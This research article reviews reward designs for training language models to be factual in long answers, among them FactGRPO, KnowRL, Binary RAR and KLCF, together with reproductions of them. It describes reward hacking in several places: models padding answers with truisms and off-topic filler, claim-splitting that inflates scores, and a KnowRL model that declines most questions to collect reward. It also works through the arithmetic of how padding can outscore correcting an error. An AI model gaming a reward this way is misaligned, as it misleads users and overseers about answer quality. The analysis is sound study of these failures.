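FSPO and KnowRL train models on questions with a short, known answer. A question such as "How do anti-reflective coatings on lenses work?" needs several paragraphs and has no answer key. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) use VeriScore to extract and check the claims in a long answer, and base the reward on how many are supported. They report that this lowered the share of unsupported claims by 23.1 percentage points. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) call the method FactGRPO. They reran it on a much smaller scale and found no substantial gain.

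### A reward with three terms

The reward for an answer is

R = S/(1 + T) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × W

where T is the number of extracted claims and S is the number of them with support. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one by the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ determine how much detail and relevance count. An output in the wrong format gets −1.

The first term is claim precision with an extra 1 in the denominator, which avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added the other terms because a model can raise its precision without giving better answers. An answer with one correct fact has the same perfect precision as an answer with fifty, and is much easier to produce. If the reward also counts detail, a model could still score well by reciting the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question. Something similar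 happened in an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney and that few details were available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,000 questions that Llama 4 wrote to resemble what people ask chatbots. For 3,000 of the questions, the Llama 3.1 model wrote ten answers each, with reasoning, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the most precise one. They used the remaining questions for reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO, comparing four answers to each question. VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, which was too slow for training, so they ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

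### The published results

The table gives averages over six sets of questions, including biographies and general requests. For the last column, GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model to prefer the better answer in each pair, which here is the more precise one.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
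|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Reward for precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

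The published gain in precision, from 45.0% to 68.1%, is for the model trained for precision and relevance. The main version of FactGRPO therefore has no separate reward for detail. DPO achieved almost the same precision, but its answers did much worse when judged by GPT-4o.

The model trained for precision and detail had the highest precision, but GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time. The researchers found that it had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. This is the clearest measured case of an extraction-based reward, one computed from verdicts on claims, diverging from answer quality.

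With the reward for precision alone, the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, so the table doesn't show the loss of detail that the researchers had warned about. The extra 1 in the denominator may have contributed to the rise, because it favours answers with more claims.

One published example shows both the benefit and the drawback of the training. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among its psychiatrists. The trained model left out this and many other invented details. But it also made the vague claim that the hospital, founded in 1736, "has undergone significant transformations", which is true of almost any hospital that old.

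The researchers did not have people check the claims, because of the cost. They used VeriScore for both the training reward and the final scores, but with different language models in each case.

### The arithmetic of splitting and padding

Suppose an answer makes one claim, that a Python deque can remove items from either end in constant time. The first term of the reward is then 1/2 = 0.50. If the model spreads the same content over several sentences, VeriScore might extract four claims: that a deque can remove items from the left, that it can remove them from the right, and that each of these two operations takes constant time. The first term rises to 4/5 = 0.80, although the answer contains no new information and its precision is 100% in both versions.

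Splitting claims matters less in longer answers. Going from 20 supported claims to 80 raises the score only from 0.95 to 0.99, but padding an answer that contains an error can still be worthwhile.

Suppose a programmer uses a Python list as a queue and asks how to remove the oldest item, which is at the front. The answer contains nine true claims about lists and a false conclusion, that `pop()` without an argument removes the first item. It removes the last item, so a program written this way will process the newest item first. The table compares ways of changing the answer. In the table, truisms are statements such as "Python is a programming language."

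| Version of the answer | Supported claims | S/(1 + T) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 of 10 | 0.82 |
| False claim deleted | 9 of 9 | 0.90 |
| False claim corrected | 10 of 10 | 0.91 |
| False claim kept, ten truisms added | 19 of 20 | 0.90 |

Correcting the mistake raises the score only slightly more than adding ten truisms, and adding eleven raises it to the same 10/11. The model can add truisms without knowing how `pop()` works, so padding may be easier to learn.

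The relevance term discourages padding but can't rule it out. In the main version it is worth at most 0.1, and 14 truisms raise the first term by slightly more than that (from 9/11 to 23/25). Padding would therefore raise the answer's total even if it caused the judge to reject the answer instead of preferring it. The judge is the original 8-billion-parameter model, so it might also miss the error.

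### The October 2026 reproduction

Amatya and colleagues reproduced five methods, first in setups close to the originals and then on a common benchmark with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Besides FactGRPO and KnowRL, they tested FLAME and FactAlign, which train the model on answers that a program has labelled in advance as more factual or less factual. The fifth method, FAITH, estimates whether the model can answer correctly and adjusts the reward accordingly.

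The table shows results for 490 biographies and for TruthfulQA. For the relevance column, a language model filtered out claims that did not address the prompt.

| Method | Claims per biography | Supported | Precision | Precision after relevance filter | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 42.4% |
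| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 17.0% |

No method made the model substantially more factual. FAITH had the highest precision because its biographies averaged three words. FactGRPO's only significant gain was on biographies, where F1@K after the relevance filter rose from 0.325 to 0.342. This gain was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues included the final FactGRPO run in calculating K, the number of supported claims that earns full recall.

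The reward is not to blame for FactGRPO's large drop on TruthfulQA. Accuracy was already down to 23.6% after fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began.

KnowRL's reward failed in a different way. Its factuality term needs a title to look up a Wikipedia page as evidence, but free-form prompts don't come with one, so the term gave no signal. The format term gave none either, because the model never wrote the expected tags. Only the verdict on the answer's correctness had an effect.

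That verdict can lead a model to stop answering. KnowRL gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. If the chance of being right is p, the average reward for answering is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so declining scores higher whenever p is below 2/3. Amatya and colleagues tested the released KnowRL model on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. After training, accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, which matches the published improvement. But the share of questions it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

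The reproduction is weak evidence against FactGRPO. Amatya and colleagues ran it for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number, and updated only a small adapter (a set of added weights) instead of the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718 during training. They write that this result shows the limits of a tenth of the training, not of the method. They also trained each method only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

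In another comparison, *Only Say What You Know* reports that reinforcement learning with a VeriScore reward did raise Llama-3.1-8B's average F1@K on five test sets, from 61.5 to 68.0. The same reward slightly lowered the scores of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B and raised Qwen3-14B's by 1.7 points. FactGRPO's published gain may therefore depend partly on starting from Llama.

### Filler claims in biographies

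In the reproduction, 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler claims. One prompt asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84.

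Both examples come from a first run that left out the relevance term. Including it would have lowered their rewards by at most 0.1. In a second run with the full reward, answers with more filler claims still received higher rewards on average, and the relevance term made no measurable difference to the results.

The 36% figure doesn't show that FactGRPO's training caused the filler, because the other methods with long answers had filler in up to 46% of their biographies. The relevance filter removed 1.4 supported claims per biography from the untrained model's answers and 1.1 from FactGRPO's. On general requests, it removed 4.0 and 4.4, respectively. The reproduction therefore shows that the reward favours filler, but not that a tenth of the training made the model write more of it. The published experiment in which precision rose while GPT-4o's preference for the answers fell is better evidence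 that training had an effect.

### Unstable claims and unreliable rejections

When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Because S/(1 + T) depends on the number of claims, the same answer can get a different reward each time. GRPO may therefore reinforce some answers because of how the extractor happened to split the text.

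Some of the extracted "claims" were not claims. VeriScore extracted bare song titles from a biography of the singer Mindy Smith and labelled them supported. In another biography, it counted "was a community leader" twice because of a difference in the grammatical article.

Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims from the six models without seeing the automatic verdicts. For 78% of the claims, they agreed on whether the web evidence supported the claim. Where they agreed, VeriScore's verdict matched theirs for 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. These figures imply that it rejected about a fifth of the claims that both researchers considered supported. The researchers deliberately balanced accepted and rejected claims in the sample, so the overall error rate in ordinary answers could be different.

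VeriScore's precision figures are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. When used as a reward, however, VeriScore discourages true claims that are hard to confirm and favours claims that many web pages repeat, including most truisms.

The language model's relevance labels were correct for 99% of the claims it marked relevant but only 55% of those it marked irrelevant, so the 36% figure for filler is probably too high as well.

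### Losing the whole reward for one contradiction

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more drastic reward, Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward), which does not use claim extraction. A program retrieves eight passages from web pages about the question, and the model Qwen3-32B compares them with the whole answer. The reward is 0 if the model finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

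Neither splitting nor padding raises this reward. If the passages include Python's documentation, the answer about `pop()` gets 0 no matter how many truisms it contains. Correcting or deleting the false claim raises the reward to 1.

But an answer that avoids saying anything also gets a reward of 1. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model wrote very short, uninformative answers unless they strengthened the penalty for moving away from the original model. With a suitable penalty, the average number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

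The reward can also give a model too little to learn from. If each claim independently had a 90% chance of being right, only 4% of answers with 30 claims would be free of errors. In about 71% of groups of eight such answers, every answer would contain at least one error. If the verifier caught all the errors, the model would learn nothing from those groups. In practice, the verifier misses errors that the passages don't contradict, such as an invented running time for a program, so more answers pass.

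*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) reports that rewarding only fully grounded answers made one model's answers much shorter within a few training steps. Its alternative gives partial credit, with a weight of 0.5 for grounding, 0.4 for covering what a good answer should contain and 0.1 for relevance.

### Effects on mathematics and code

Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested whether training for factuality damages other skills. The table gives scores for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge how helpful the answers are, and Minerva contains university-level quantitative problems.

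| Test | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, share of claims that are wrong | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Mathematics, GSM8K | 92.8 | 92.2 | 93.4 |
| Mathematics, Minerva | 80.7 | 79.0 | 82.3 |
| Code, HumanEval | 83.5 | 83.4 | 86.1 |
| Code, MBPP | 67.4 | 66.9 | 67.6 |

Neither reward changed the mathematics and code scores much. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, no score on these four tests changed by more than one point. The VeriScore reward clearly hurt only the general answers. The model trained with it learned to add irrelevant facts and to replace informative details with vague, trivially true statements.

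The stable scores don't show that these rewards are safe to use on mathematical solutions or programs. The training prompts had little to do with mathematics or code, which Chen, Asai and colleagues suggest is why those skills barely changed. They also stopped training early to limit any damage. They measured how training affected the model's ability to reach a correct answer or write a working program, but didn't test rewards based on the claims in a technical explanation.

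The next table separates what researchers have measured from what follows only by inference for technical answers.

| Failure | Where researchers measured it | Technical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Filler claims earn a reward | biographies | inferred from the formula |
| Answers become less helpful as precision rises | biographies and general prompts | inferred |
| The claim list changes between runs | biographies and general prompts | inferred |
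| VeriScore rejects supported claims | biographies and general prompts | inferred, and possibly worse because web pages rarely state a new inference |
| True claims outweigh a decisive false one | nowhere | calculated for the invented `pop()` answer |
| Training for factuality damages mathematics and code skills | mathematics and code tests | measured, with almost no effect |

FactGRPO's training questions include technical ones, such as what a DNS resolver does in a computer network, but Chen, Kulikov and colleagues do not report separate results for these.

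### Rewarding what the model already knows

KLCF (Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning Framework) rewards a model for stating facts it already knows. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) first have the original model answer each question eight times. They extract the claims from these answers, check them against Wikipedia and collect the supported ones in a checklist, leaving out duplicates and unimportant facts. They also use the checked claims to train a small model that estimates how likely a claim is to be true. The reinforcement learning itself requires no searches.

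The main part of the reward is

¼ × recall + ¼ × checklist precision + ½ × truthfulness

Recall is the share of the checklist that the answer states correctly. Checklist precision is the number of items it states correctly divided by the number it states correctly or wrongly. Truthfulness is the small model's average score across the answer's claims. Other terms cover general quality, length and format.

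Padding raises the reward much less here than under FactGRPO. Suppose the ten claims in the `pop()` answer correspond to ten checklist items, and the small model scores every true claim 1 and the false one 0. The reward is then 0.90. Adding ten truisms raises truthfulness from 0.90 to 0.95 but doesn't affect the other two parts, so the reward rises only to 0.925, before any length penalty. Correcting the error would raise the reward to 1.

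On Qwen2.5-14B, KLCF raised the average FActScore from 46.8% to 61.2%. It also raised recall on LongFact from 0.61 to 0.78 and precision slightly, from 0.69 to 0.70. Both the checklist and the truthfulness score were necessary. With only the checklist, FActScore rose by two points. With only the truthfulness score, FActScore reached 69.6%, but recall on a set of Wikipedia-based questions fell from 0.66 to 0.37.

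The checklist is less suitable for technical answers. A correct conclusion can be on the list only if the original model states it in at least one of its eight attempts and Wikipedia supports it. A diagnosis of a bug in one user's program would meet neither condition, unless the bug is common. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't teach new facts and could reinforce the original model's mistakes, although the check against Wikipedia reduces that risk. The method also doesn't reward individual steps of reasoning.

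### Giving claims unequal weight

Other proposals keep claim extraction but change which claims count. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could get perfect precision by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times, so it counts only claims that are informative and not repeated. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) tests each sentence against the question without the sources, to exclude trivially true ones. *Thomson* (2026) describes a training system that judges whether each extracted claim is true and how relevant it is to the question.

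These filters would remove much of the padding from the `pop()` answer, but the nine relevant true claims would still outweigh the false one. *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) addresses this problem with a precision metric for research reports. The metric separates the main claims, which answer the question, from the subclaims that support them, and multiplies each main claim's score by the average score of its subclaims. A wrong main claim therefore gets 0 even if all its subclaims are right.

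By that rule, the `pop()` answer would score 0. But the metric compares each claim with a known correct answer, which FactGRPO's training questions don't have.
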